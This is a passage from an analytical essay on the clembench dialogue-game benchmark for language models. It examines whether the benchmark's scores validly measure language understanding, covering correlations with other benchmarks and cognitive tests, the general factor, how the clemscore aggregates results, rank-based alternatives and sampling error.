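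Horst and colleagues think that reinforcement learning taught the model to follow instructions in general. Its IFEval score didn't improve, but IFEval uses single prompts and may not measure the skills needed for a game of many turns. Either way, there is only weak evidence that the model got better at understanding language, beyond following the rules of games.

Imitation raised the larger model's score on unseen games by seven points, and this time most of the gain was in quality, which rose from 58 to 64. The same kind of training carried over to other games in one model but not in the other. When training fails to carry over, the cause may be the model or the method, and the games may still require a common capability. After this training, the larger model's average on two broad tests of knowledge and reasoning fell from 61 to 45.

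A follow-up competition, the LM Playschool Challenge, makes this kind of test harder to prepare for. According to Li, the final evaluation includes 1,272 secret episodes from familiar kinds of games and 360 episodes from kinds of games that the organisers keep secret.

Nagar and Tan's tic-tac-toe models show that reinforcement learning can also produce rather narrow skills. Their best model, with 1.5 billion parameters, reached 73% accuracy on boards described in words but only 44% on the same boards drawn with characters. When the researchers rotated or mirrored a board, their trained models chose the corresponding move only about 57% of the time. Some of these mismatches are harmless, because a position can have several equally good moves. But a player who understood the board as a spatial layout shouldn't lose so much accuracy when the board is drawn instead of described.

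In August 2026, Momentè and colleagues tested how training a model on one clembench game affects its performance on others. They trained separate copies of a model on 15 tasks, each consisting of one player's role in a game, such as describing or guessing in Taboo. In several cases, training on a different game helped more than training on the game itself. Sometimes training on one game helped with a second, while training on the second made the model worse at the first. Training on spatial games, such as exploring rooms or reconstructing a grid, helped most with other games, including purely verbal ones like Taboo.

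The developers' original classification doesn't predict this. It links Taboo to knowledge of language and the world and the drawing game to knowledge of the situation, so training on one shouldn't help much with the other. Perhaps both depend on something the classification treats as minor, such as keeping track of earlier turns. Momentè and colleagues also compared how training on each game had changed the network's parameters, but when two games had changed them in similar ways, training on one did not reliably improve results on the other. Each task had only about 20 test episodes, so one win or loss shifts a success rate by about five percentage points, and some of the smaller effects may be due to chance.

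## Whether game scores agree with other measures

Another way to find out what a game measures is to compare its scores with scores on other tests. If Taboo depends on understanding language, models that do well at it should also do well on other tests of understanding. That agreement would be convergent evidence. Taboo scores should agree less with scores on tests of different abilities, such as arithmetic, and that weaker agreement would be discriminant evidence.

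### Traits and methods

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, explained why a test needs both convergent and discriminant evidence. A test's scores depend on both the trait it measures, such as effort, and the method it uses, such as asking people to rate each other. Two tests may therefore agree because they measure the same trait or only because they use the same method. To find out which, researchers must measure at least two traits by at least two methods and compare all the correlations.

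One of their examples uses Mayo's data on 166 people, which includes both peer ratings and objective measures of each person's intelligence and effort.

| | Rated intelligence | Rated effort | Measured intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated effort | 0.66 | | |
| Measured intelligence | 0.46 | 0.29 | |
| Measured effort | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

Rated intelligence correlates at 0.46 with measured intelligence, and rated effort at 0.40 with measured effort. These figures are weaker convergent evidence than they look, because rated intelligence correlates just as well with measured effort, with which it shares neither a trait nor a method. The two ratings also correlate more with each other (0.66) than either does with the objective measure of the same trait. Since the objective measures barely correlate with each other (0.10), the raters probably let a good general opinion of someone influence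 both ratings.

A test can also fail because it agrees too well with tests of something else. Campbell and Fiske give the example of a social intelligence test from the 1930s. Its subtests on remembering faces, sense of humour and recognising mental states correlated at only 0.23 to 0.31 with each other. Each correlated more highly with a subtest of ordinary mental ability, so there was no evidence that social intelligence was a separate trait. Game scores meant to measure language understanding could likewise correlate more highly with tests of another ability than with each other.

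Campbell and Fiske also distinguish validity from reliability, which is agreement between very similar methods. The 0.71 correlation between the old and new versions of clembench is mainly evidence of reliability. Evidence of validity has to come from tests that work differently from clembench.

### User votes and question sets

Beyer and colleagues compared clembench's 2024 ranking with two others. One came from Chatbot Arena, as LM Arena was then called, and the other from HELM, a large collection of fixed tasks. They used a measure called Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of models:

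τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Tau is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. For the 30 models that clembench shared with Chatbot Arena, tau was 0.65. If there were no ties, the two rankings ordered about 359 of the 435 pairs of models the same way. For the 18 models it shared with HELM, tau was 0.39, so the rankings agreed on about 106 of 153 pairs, again assuming no ties.

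Beyer and colleagues conclude that clembench's results are closer to those from real interaction. The gap between the two correlations is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because they come from different and fairly small sets of models. A rough calculation that treats the sets as independent samples gives about a 10% chance of a gap this large if the true correlations were equal.

Even if the gap is real, it may come from training rather than a shared ability to use language. Developers train chat models to follow instructions and write replies that people like. More of this training would probably help a model follow the Game Master's rules, which raises its clemscore, and also help it win votes. It might matter less for HELM, whose prompts include worked examples of what an answer should look like. Beyer and colleagues attribute part of the open models' progress on clembench to better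 rule-following.

Correlating the votes separately with the percentage played and the quality score could test this explanation. If only the percentage played correlated with the votes, chat training would be the more likely cause. If the quality score did too, that would be stronger evidence that games and votes reflect a common ability.

Hakimov and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2026 with five leading models. The clemscore's tau was 0.60 with LM Arena, 0.40 with GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions), 0.20 with Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields) and 0.00 with BrowseComp (finding information on the web). They note that agreement is lower for tests further from interactive language use, as they would expect if games measured something existing benchmarks miss.

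However, five models form only ten pairs, so reversing the order of one pair changes tau by 0.2. Two unrelated rankings of five models would reach a tau of 0.60 or more about 12% of the time. Hakimov and colleagues acknowledge that the figures are descriptive and not statistically significant. They also attribute much of the disagreement to Nemotron-3-Ultra, an open Nvidia model that ranked third of the five on clembench but 91st on LM Arena. It was probably the lowest of the five there, in which case both pairs on which the two rankings disagree include it.

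Low agreement with other benchmarks is also hard to interpret, because a noisy score would produce it too. *Evaluating from Benign to Dynamic Adversarial* (2025) presents Squid Game, a benchmark based on the challenges in the television series. Its scores correlated at only 0.37 with Chatbot Arena, and the researchers took this as a sign that their games measure a separate dimension of ability. For clembench, a high correlation with Chatbot Arena had been considered a favourable result. Researchers can interpret almost any correlation favourably if they haven't said in advance what it should be.

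Other game benchmarks have produced more plausible patterns, but they also tested few models. *lmgame-Bench* (2025) tested 13 models on video games and found that scores on the puzzle games Sokoban and Tetris agreed most with scores on maths and coding tests. Scores on Ace Attorney, a text-heavy courtroom game, agreed most with scores on language tests. *General Modular Harness for LLM Agents in Multi-Turn Gaming Environments* (2025) compared games with 20 benchmarks but used only eight models. With so many comparisons and so few models, some strong correlations are likely to arise by chance.

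### Games and cognitive tests

Momentè and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which abilities contribute to the scores. They tested eight open models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, on seven clembench games and two question sets, MMLU and BBH. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on 57 academic subjects, and BBH is a mixture of hard tasks involving language, maths and common sense. The models also took 11 cognitive tests, based on the researchers' psychological classification of abilities.

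In the working memory test, the model reads a series of letters and says whether each matches the one three places earlier. In the emotional intelligence test, it reads a short dialogue and rates how strongly a character feels each of four emotions. Momentè and colleagues also included scores on IFEval, the instruction-following test, and chose only models that averaged above 70% on it.

They then calculated Kendall's tau between the cognitive tests and the other scores, leaving out plain Wordle and the drawing game because the models did so badly at them. The table compares private/shared with MMLU. An asterisk marks a correlation significant at the 5% level.

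| Test | Private/shared | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional intelligence | 0.98* | 0.36 |
| Working memory | 0.62* | 0.50 |
| Theory of mind | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Logical reasoning | 0.33 | 0.93* |
| Pragmatics (irony, hints and so on) | 0.33 | 0.93* |
| Cognitive flexibility | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Social reasoning | −0.04 | −0.21 |
| IFEval | 0.69* | 0.64* |

Momentè and colleagues conclude that causal and logical reasoning correlate with scores on both games and question sets, while working memory and emotional intelligence correlate significantly only with game scores. This seems to fit the idea that games test something closer to conversation than question sets do.

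The highest correlation, a tau of 0.98, means that private/shared and the emotional intelligence test put all eight models in the same order, apart from one tie. But a conversation about travel plans doesn't obviously involve judging emotions. Private/shared is meant to test the agent model, yet its correlation with the theory-of-mind test is only 0.33. Because the pragmatics test is about understanding what speakers mean, a supporter of the game would have expected it to agree better with private/shared than with MMLU, but it agrees far better with MMLU.

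The test methods may explain some of this. The working memory and emotional intelligence tests require the model to write an answer, as the games do. For the logic and pragmatics tests, the researchers compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the listed options. BBH, which they scored the same way, correlates at 0.86 with both. Method can't explain everything, because the cognitive flexibility test also requires written answers but hardly correlates with private/shared.

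Every game in the published table correlates significantly with IFEval, a test of instruction following, from 0.62 for the reference game to 0.76 for Wordle with a clue and a critic. This is a more general problem for the games, because a game that mainly measured instruction following would produce the same result. The correlations may be even higher among models in general, since choosing only models with good IFEval scores would normally weaken them.

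Taboo and Wordle with a clue have identical correlations with IFEval, planning, cognitive flexibility and social reasoning, so they probably ranked the models nearly the same way. We would expect this agreement from the developers' classification, which lists the same kinds of knowledge for both games, but it could also come from a general difference between strong and weak models.

### How much eight models can show

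The full table has 84 correlations, one for each pairing of the five games and two question sets with the 12 tests. At the 5% level, up to about four of them could be significant by chance even if nothing were related. Momentè and colleagues report no correction for this. A strict correction divides 0.05 by 84, so with eight models a correlation has to be above about 0.9 to be significant. The correlation of 0.98 and MMLU's two correlations of 0.93 are still significant under this correction. The correlation between working memory and private/shared is not, and neither are any of the games' correlations with IFEval.

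Two correlations do not necessarily differ just because one is significant and the other is not. Working memory correlates significantly with the game private/shared (0.62) but not with MMLU (0.50). The working memory test puts 22 pairs of models in the same order as private/shared does, and 21 pairs in the same order as MMLU does. To claim that working memory matters more for games, researchers would have to test the difference between the two correlations, which is tiny here.

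Model size could also explain many of these results. Five of the eight models have 13 billion parameters or fewer, and the other three have at least 32 billion. If every large model beat every small one on two tests that otherwise had nothing in common, the tests would agree on all 15 pairs of a large and a small model and on about half of the other 13 pairs. Tau would then average 15 ÷ 28, or about 0.54, close to the figure for working memory. This size difference alone would not be enough to produce 0.98, but the two tests with that result might both be sensitive to finer differences in general quality.

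Momentè and colleagues call their analysis speculative because researchers still lack cognitive tests designed for language models. They warn that the tests they borrowed may not measure the intended abilities. They had the models answer without first reasoning step by step, and acknowledge that other ways of prompting might affect games and question sets differently. They recommend new experiments designed for models, along with studies of the models' internal workings.

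Momentè and colleagues' other main conclusion is that games tell models apart better than question sets do. For example, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B scored about the same on MMLU and BBH but very differently on private/shared, the drawing game and the two Wordle variants with a clue. They take this as a sign that size is not the only thing that matters for using language in interaction.

A benchmark has to separate models to rank them, but it can separate them by something other than understanding. Counting how often each model wrote the required "CLUE:" would have separated the models of 2023 well, but it wouldn't have measured understanding. Momentè and colleagues also compare models by the ratio of their scores, which exaggerates differences near zero. Scores of 2 and 6 have a ratio of 3, while scores of 60 and 80 have a ratio of 1.3.

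### The general factor

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, which he explained by a single underlying ability. Statisticians can look for such a general factor by calculating how much of the variation in many scores a single hidden quantity could account for. In people, it is usually about half.

In language models, a single factor tends to explain more of the variance in test scores. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the share at 66%, but thought the similarity of their tests might have inflated it. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. An earlier and smaller analysis by Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language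 model capabilities*, also found mostly positive correlations but divided the scores among three factors: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that one factor accounted for 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks. Krakauer suggests several causes besides a common ability: later models are better than earlier ones at nearly everything, models' training data overlap, and companies work to improve their results on known benchmarks. On four benchmarks, the factor's share fell from 92% to 64% once models specialised in reasoning appeared. That could mean abilities are becoming more separate, but the 64% figure comes from only four models.

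A general factor makes it easy to mistake a common cause for a common ability. Suppose that scores in a game and scores on a history quiz each correlate at 0.8 with model size, and that the two have nothing else in common. They will still correlate with each other at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If the observed correlation were 0.75, we could estimate how much agreement would remain among models of the same size:

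(0.75 − 0.64) ÷ (1 − 0.64) ≈ 0.31

A correlation between scores on a game and on another language test is weak evidence that the game measures language understanding until researchers have compared it with the correlation that model size and general quality would produce anyway. An impressive correlation can turn out to be modest after that comparison.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied Campbell and Fiske's ideas to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. After excluding eight benchmarks that didn't separate the models well or had formatting problems, they found that tests of reasoning agreed with tests of knowledge about as well as they agreed with each other. These benchmarks may therefore be unable to distinguish reasoning from knowledge.

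Agreement between benchmarks also depended on how they were scored, which is the same problem as with Mayo's ratings. Desai and colleagues compared tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusing harmful requests. Some tests were multiple-choice, and others took free answers that either had to match a stored answer or were judged by another model. A shared format predicted agreement between two benchmarks better than a shared concept did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138).

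In one case, Desai and colleagues could see from the questions why BBQ, a benchmark meant to measure social bias, measured the wrong thing. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The correct answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy scores agreed more with reasoning tests than with other tests of bias.

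Some benchmarks meant to measure different things did produce different results. Models that scored well on refusing harmful requests tended to score badly on tests that penalize refusing harmless ones, so discriminant evidence is possible even with a general factor. However, Desai and colleagues didn't control for the general factor, and their study included only single-turn tasks, so it gives no direct evidence about dialogue games.

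### Modelling size and capability together

Kearns tried to separate model size from capability in the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 kinds of task from BBH. The average correlation between two tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score predictable from model size. Size explained some of the agreement between tasks, but much of it remained.

In a standard factor model, a language model's scores x depend on a few hidden capabilities f and on error e:

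x = Lf + e

L contains numbers that express how much each task depends on each capability. Kearns added an equation for the capabilities themselves:

f = w log n + u

Here n is the number of parameters, w is how strongly each capability grows with size, and u is the part of capability that size doesn't explain. Capability can then increase with size and still differ between models of the same size. Kearns also replaced the usual straight-line relation between capability and score with an S-shaped curve, because scores on multiple-choice tasks start at the level of guessing and flatten near 100%.

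When the analysis assumed linear relationships and left out model size, the largest factor accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. In the full analysis, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns interprets these as simple counting and parsing, a feeling for meaning (as in recognising sarcasm), and keeping track of things over several steps. The third appeared mostly in the largest models.

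Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was an illusory stand-in for size. But without the size term, the S-shaped curve gave factors of 41%, 37% and 14%, nearly the same as the full model. The change of curve therefore seems to have broken up the dominant factor, and the size term added little. A measure that balances fit against complexity did favour including size, although absolute fit became slightly worse.

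The full model also predicted scores on tasks that Kearns had held back. Its average error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an existing method, and it did better on 12 of the 19 tasks. The difference in average error could easily be chance (p = 0.64). Caution is also needed about the large sample because many models on public leaderboards are variants of one another. Ilić and Gignac had cut a similar collection from 3,862 models to 591 to remove redundant ones.

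Kearns acknowledges that the analysis is exploratory, supports no causal claims and covers only multiple-choice questions, but the idea behind it would still be useful for games. If larger models understand language better because they are larger, subtracting everything that correlates with size would also remove real differences in understanding. Treating size as one cause of capability avoids this, but researchers then need several good tests of each capability to identify the hidden quantities.

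### What a convincing study of games would need

Campbell and Fiske's design would be a good start. It might look like this for two of the abilities in Schlangen's model, with a game, a question set and a conversation as the methods:

| Ability | Game | Question set | Conversation with a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking what a partner knows | Private/shared | Who knows what in a story | Explaining a plan to someone who knows part of it |
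| Tracking a situation | Drawing game | Where things are in a described room | Helping someone rearrange a room |

Scores in the same row should agree more than scores in the same column. If private/shared agreed better with the drawing game than with the other two tests of what a partner knows, the format of the games would probably be responsible. The researchers should publish these predictions before collecting the scores, so they can't count both high and low correlations as successes.

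They would also need many more than eight models. A study needs about 85 independent cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3, and models from the same family are not fully independent. Desai and colleagues resampled whole families when they estimated uncertainty, and a study of games could do the same. They also published their scores for all 53 models, so clembench's developers could run the games on those models and compare the results with dozens of benchmarks.

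The sample should include models of similar size with different training, and versions of the same base model with different amounts of chat training. Reporting the percentage played separately from the quality score would help show whether a correlation comes from following the rules or from playing well. Researchers should also test directly whether one correlation is larger than another.

Such a study would support Private/shared as a test of what a partner knows if, among models of similar general ability, its scores agreed more with the other tests of this skill than with the drawing game or IFEval. If its scores agreed equally with all of them, Private/shared would have the same problem as the 1930s test of social intelligence.

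## How game play becomes a single score

Researchers need one score per game to correlate games with other tests, and one overall score to rank models. Premise 4 is that these scores reflect how well the model played. Whether they do depends on how clembench grades each game's episodes and combines the results across games.

### Grading an episode

Wordle, like Taboo, gives more points for winning in fewer guesses. According to Chalamalasetti and colleagues, a win on the nth guess scores 100 ÷ n points in both games, so one lucky first guess in Wordle scores as much as six wins on the sixth and last guess.

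The published Wordle scores don't fit this rule. GPT-4 solved 7 of 30 puzzles in 2023, so its average should be at least 3.89, even if each solution took all six guesses. The results table gives 3.67. Beyer and colleagues scored 72 when they played Wordle themselves, but someone who solved every puzzle on the second guess would average only 50. They had corrected some scoring rules by then, so the human score and the 2023 model scores are probably on different scales.

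The drawing game measures how far the partner's grid overlaps with the target. Precision (P) is the share of the partner's filled cells that are right, and recall (R) is the share of the target's filled cells that the partner got. The quality score is their harmonic mean, called F1, times 100:

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

If the target has five filled cells and the partner fills all 25 with the right letter, precision is 0.2 and recall is 1, and the partner scores 33 points without showing any skill. The reference game gives no partial credit, so pure guessing also averages 33.

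In private/shared, the chance correction for the private answers is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The game's score is the harmonic mean of kappa and the accuracy of the answers in the main conversation. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values. In one version of the game, the model tells a questioner which number belongs to which letter. In the episodes GPT-3 finished, it gave every number correctly, but its private answers were no better than chance, so its quality score was 0.6. An ordinary average would have been about 50.

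A score of 33 can therefore come from winning Taboo on the last guess, filling in a grid blindly, or guessing at random in the reference game. But a model that guesses its private answers in the private/shared game scores about zero.

The choice of measure greatly affects the score. GPT-4's quality score in the drawing game was 89, but only 18 of its 31 finished drawings were perfect. If the drawing game had used all-or-nothing scoring, as the reference game does, GPT-4 would have scored 58, and GPT-3.5 would have dropped from 60 to 5. Partial credit is suited to measuring how much information got across, and all-or-nothing scoring to measuring whether the players achieved the goal.

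### The formula

With N games, where p is the percentage played in each game and q its quality score, the formula is:

clemscore = (p₁ + … + p_N) ÷ N × (q₁ + … + q_N) ÷ N ÷ 100

The table shows the 2023 results for three models, with the percentage played before the slash and the quality score after it. These figures are useful for following the arithmetic but are no guide to current models.

| Game | GPT-4 | Claude 1.3 | GPT-3.5 |
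|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo | 94.92 / 76.19 | 76.92 / 68.75 | 69.49 / 71.95 |
| Wordle | 100 / 3.67 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| Wordle with a clue | 100 / 49.67 | 100 / 30.56 | 93.33 / 28.57 |
| Wordle with a clue and a critic | 100 / 49.11 | 46.43 / 30.77 | 76.67 / 13.19 |
| Drawing | 77.5 / 89.06 | 0 / none | 97.5 / 60.28 |
| Reference | 100 / 75 | 100 / 82.5 | 100 / 55 |
| Private/shared | 100 / 90.79 | 100 / 84.87 | 64 / 72.83 |
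| Average | 96.06 / 61.93 | 74.76 / 49.58 | 85.86 / 43.12 |
| Clemscore | 59.5 | 37.06 | 37.02 |

GPT-4's percentages add up to 672.42 and its quality scores to 433.49. Dividing both by seven gives 96.06 and 61.93, and 96.06 × 61.93 ÷ 100 is about 59.5.

### Claude and GPT-3.5

Claude 1.3 and GPT-3.5 have nearly the same score, although GPT-3.5 finished more episodes and Claude played better in most of the games it finished. Claude finished none of its 40 drawing episodes, so it has no quality score for that game. The formula therefore divides its total quality of 297.45 by six games instead of seven.

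Leaving out a score has the same effect as filling in the average of the others. The published figure is therefore the one Claude would have received if it had scored 49.6 in the drawing game, and there is little reason to think it would have. Chalamalasetti and colleagues print one of its attempts. The target had the letter R all the way down the first and third columns, but Claude's instruction was to fill the first row with R.

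Other ways of combining the same results break the tie, and the winner depends on the method. The first row of this table comes from Chalamalasetti and colleagues, and the other rows are new calculations from their figures.

| Rule | Claude 1.3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Published clemscore | 37.06 | 37.02 |
| Count Claude's missing drawing quality as zero | 31.8 | 37.0 |
| Multiply within each game, then average | 37.9 | 35.3 |
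| Merge the three Wordle versions into one game | 46.1 | 46.1 |
| Give points only for perfect drawings | 37.1 | 30.3 |

For the second row, 297.45 ÷ 7 is 42.49, and 42.49 × 74.76 ÷ 100 is about 31.8. This calculation puts Claude five points behind, but it counts the same failure twice, because the unfinished drawings have already lowered Claude's average percentage played.

The third row multiplies the two numbers for each game before averaging. Claude's Taboo result becomes 76.92 × 68.75 ÷ 100 = 52.88, and so on:

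- Claude: (52.88 + 0 + 30.56 + 14.29 + 0 + 82.50 + 84.87) ÷ 7 = 37.9
- GPT-3.5: (50.00 + 0 + 26.66 + 10.11 + 58.77 + 55.00 + 46.61) ÷ 7 = 35.3

Now Claude leads, because it finished every episode of its two best games. GPT-3.5 falls behind because it finished only 64% of its episodes of private/shared, its best game. The published formula can't account for this because it averages before it multiplies.

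A gap of 0.04 points would be too small to distinguish from sampling error. But the choice of rule changes the gap by several points, and running more episodes would not show which rule is right.

Multiplying within each game seems the best of these rules because the result is easy to interpret. It is the average quality of all episodes in a game, counting unfinished ones as zero. The rule also needs no special treatment for Claude's drawings, which score zero.

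Multiplying within each game also removes the incentive to break the format instead of losing. GPT-4 finished all 40 episodes of the reference game and lost ten. If it had broken the format in those ten instead, its percentage played in that game would have dropped to 75, but its quality would have risen to 100, because only wins would be left to count. Its clemscore would have risen from 59.5 to 60.6 without any more wins. Multiplying within each game gives 75 for the reference game in both cases.

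Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues (2023) study missing scores more generally in *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation*. They warn that dropping incomplete data or ignoring a task can bias a ranking. They instead consider every complete ranking that fits the known results. If A beat B on a task and nobody tested C, then C could come first, second or third, and the method gives all three possibilities equal weight. This makes sense when a score is missing because a model was too expensive to run. But Claude did attempt the drawing game, so treating its result as unknown would be too lenient.

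### Quality on finished episodes only

The other problem with quality scores is that the finished episodes may not be typical. The open model Falcon finished only two episodes in the 2023 benchmark, one in each of the Wordle variants with a clue, and won both. Its quality scores were 50 and 100, so its average quality was 75, the highest of any model and well above GPT-4's 61.93. Its clemscore was only 0.71, because the clemscore multiplies average quality by the percentage of episodes played.

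Vicuna, another open model, had a perfect quality score in Taboo, based on the three episodes it finished. Two had target words from the most common third, one had a word from the middle third, and none had a word from the rarest third. GPT-3.5 averaged 87 on the common words and 57 on the rare ones, so Vicuna's score probably came from easier words. A fairer comparison of quality would use only the instances that both models finished.

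### Rules, formats and skill

The percentage played is supposed to separate following the rules from playing well, but the two overlap. Avoiding forbidden words is a large part of what makes Taboo difficult, yet a clue that contains one counts as breaking the rules, so it lowers the percentage played and does not affect the quality score.

The games also differ in how many mistakes they allow. In the 2023 version, Wordle gave a player two more chances after a badly formed reply, while a missing label ended a Taboo episode at once. Private/shared allowed up to five attempts at each private question but no retries in the main conversation. A model that often omits labels could therefore be unaffected in one game and lose most of its episodes in another.

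Longer games also offer more opportunities for mistakes. If a model got the format wrong in 2% of its messages and could not retry, it would finish 96% of reference games, which take two messages, but only 67% of drawing games that took 20. Some of the difference between two games' percentages therefore comes from their length.

Multiplying rule-following by skill hides which of the two a model lacks. A model that finishes 60% of its episodes with a quality of 90 gets the same score of 54 as one that finishes 90% with a quality of 60, though the two are very different for a claim about language understanding. The first might improve a great deal with a more forgiving parser, while the second needs to play better.

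### How much each game counts

Each game has the same weight in the average, however many episodes it has. Three of the seven games are forms of Wordle, so Wordle has 43% of the weight. In a suite of 14 games, the same three would have 21%. Counting the three as one game raises GPT-4's score from 59.5 to 69.0. The developers left out the two variants with a clue when they measured human performance, because these "are only variants of the main wordle game" (Beyer and colleagues). clembench's web page still lists all three separately among seven text games.

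Games with equal weight can also differ in their influence on the ranking, because a game's influence depends on how much its scores vary between models. The three models in the table scored between 0 and 3.67 in plain Wordle and between 13 and 49 in the version with a critic. Plain Wordle therefore lowered all three averages by about the same amount and did little to separate the models. The designers don't choose how much a game's scores vary, and the variation changes as models improve.

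Averaging also lets a strength in one game make up for a weakness in another. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) examines the case of a developer who trains a model on a few of a benchmark's tasks. With 14 equally weighted games, a model that trails by two points on average quality can catch up by gaining 28 points in a single game. Within the private/shared game, the harmonic mean prevents such compensation, since a model that fails at one half scores almost nothing. Nobody has argued that compensation should be possible between games but not within one. If situated language understanding needs all the parts of Schlangen's model together, an average that lets one part replace another is a questionable way to measure it.

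### Adding up ranks instead of scores

Several researchers have proposed combining rankings instead of scores, as in an election where the tasks are the voters and the models are the candidates. *What are the best systems?* (Colombo, Noiry and colleagues, 2022) uses an example with three invented systems and six tasks to show how averages can mislead. Lower scores are better, and system A has the best average and C the worst. Removing the third task reverses the order, because its scores run from 10 to 15 while most of the others are below 3.

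Their ideal is the Kemeny consensus, the ranking that disagrees with the tasks' own rankings on as few pairs of models as possible. It is hard to compute, so they approximate it with the Borda count, which adds up each model's ranks. On three established benchmarks, averaging and ranking gave the same best system and mostly the same order (Kendall's tau was 0.82 to 0.92). But on the multilingual benchmark XTREME, the system with the third-best average came sixth by ranks. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) offers other voting rules for the same purpose.

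Ranks would solve only part of clembench's problem. All its games use a scale from 0 to 100, so no game can dominate as the third task does in the example. With ranks, we don't have to assume that ten points mean the same in Taboo as in the drawing game. If we compare Claude with GPT-3.5 on the within-game products, Claude wins five games, ties one and loses one. But Claude's total failure at drawing then counts no more than GPT-3.5's three-point deficit in Taboo.

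Ranking rules have a further weakness: adding a model can change how the existing models rank against each other. Zhang and Hardt (2024) give a small example in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*. Three models compete on nine tasks, and the rule counts how often each beats another. The first two tie with ten wins each. Then a fourth model joins, without changing the order of the other three on any task. The second model beats it on all nine tasks, but the first beats it on only six, so the second now ranks above the first.

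The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that a rule for combining rankings of three or more candidates will sometimes let a third candidate affect the order of two others if it works for any set of rankings, respects unanimous preferences and doesn't let one voter decide everything. In more than half of the 11 ranking-based benchmarks that Zhang and Hardt tested, adding weaker models could move one of the leading models by at least half the places in the leaders' table.

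Zhang and Hardt found a problem with averaging scores that is related to Arrow's theorem, though the theorem itself doesn't apply to averages. They replaced some of the correct answers in each task with random ones, which shrinks the differences between models on that task without changing their expected order. Then they searched for the proportion of random answers in each task that changed the overall ranking most. The more differently the tasks ranked the models, the more the overall ranking could change (a correlation of 0.96 across benchmarks, including two artificial extremes). This is a worst case, and it amounts to giving some tasks much less weight, which not everyone would call an irrelevant change. The result still matters for clembench, which Zhang and Hardt didn't test, because games that cover different parts of language understanding should sometimes rank models differently.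 The more they do, the more the overall ranking depends on weights that nobody has justified.

More recently, researchers have looked for conditions under which a single ranking makes sense. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, combined measures of accuracy, speed and output length for models on MMLU's 57 subjects. In formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two, so majority voting produced no winner. They found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects. A subject counted if it had at least one cycle among the models and measures they searched, so the figure doesn't mean that most comparisons fail.

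Majority voting does give a consistent ranking if the models can be placed in a line so that each measure ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. Gordienko and colleagues found that this condition held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of 3,486 combinations of models and measures. clembench's developers could run the same check on their games. Rankings from different games would probably conflict less than rankings by accuracy and speed, because strong models tend to do better at most games.

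A simpler precaution is to combine the results in more than one way and see whether the conclusion changes. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026), an evaluation of an Italian model, reports both average accuracy and average rank, and the model leads its Italian rivals on both. GPT-4's 2023 lead over Claude and GPT-3.5 stays above 15 points under every rule in the table above, but the order of Claude and GPT-3.5 depends on the rule.

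### The case for one number

Beyer and colleagues listed 53 models in May 2024 and recommended clembench as a basis for choosing one to build an interactive system. People making that choice can't read thousands of transcripts, and a single score is good enough for drawing up a shortlist. Multiplying by the percentage played also makes sense for this purpose, because a program that expects replies in a fixed form can't use even an excellent reply in another form.

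A single score also makes progress easy to follow. The best open model trailed the best closed one by 55 points in June 2023, 41 in November and about 23 in May 2024. These gaps are fairly safe to compare because each comes from a single version of the benchmark. Scores from different versions are not safe to compare. The same release of GPT-4 scored 60.90 in November 2023 and 51.09 in May 2024, after the developers had revised the benchmark.

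Schlangen and colleagues describe the clemscore as "the condensed form of all metrics", but they don't ask anyone to rely on it alone. The program also saves every transcript and the detailed results for each game. When they compared OpenAI's o3-mini with people, they used average quality on the four games that people had played (82.23 against 86.93) and noted separately that the people had finished every episode. For claims about understanding, each game's quality score and number of finished episodes together are better evidence than the clemscore.

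## What a difference in score between two models shows

Schlangen wrote that scoring a game makes it possible to compare models "with the usual caveats", but didn't say what they were. Premise 5 depends on these caveats, because one model can outscore another without having more of the capability. The higher score may come from luck, a better partner, training on similar games, or a prompt that happened to suit the model.

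### Sampling error

In the 2023 reference game, Claude 1.3 scored 82.5 and GPT-4 scored 75, which means that Claude's pairs picked the right grid in 33 of 40 episodes and GPT-4's in 30. With another 40 grids, both results would have been somewhat different. The standard error estimates how much a score would typically vary from one such sample to the next. It is the standard deviation of the individual results divided by the square root of their number:

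- Claude: 38.48 ÷ √40 ≈ 6.1
- GPT-4: 43.85 ÷ √40 ≈ 6.9

Claude's 7.5-point lead over GPT-4 has a standard error of √(6.1² + 6.9²) ≈ 9.2 points, which is larger than the lead. A 95% interval for the true difference runs from 11 points in GPT-4's favour to 26 in Claude's. Two equally good models would differ by 7.5 points or more about 40% of the time.

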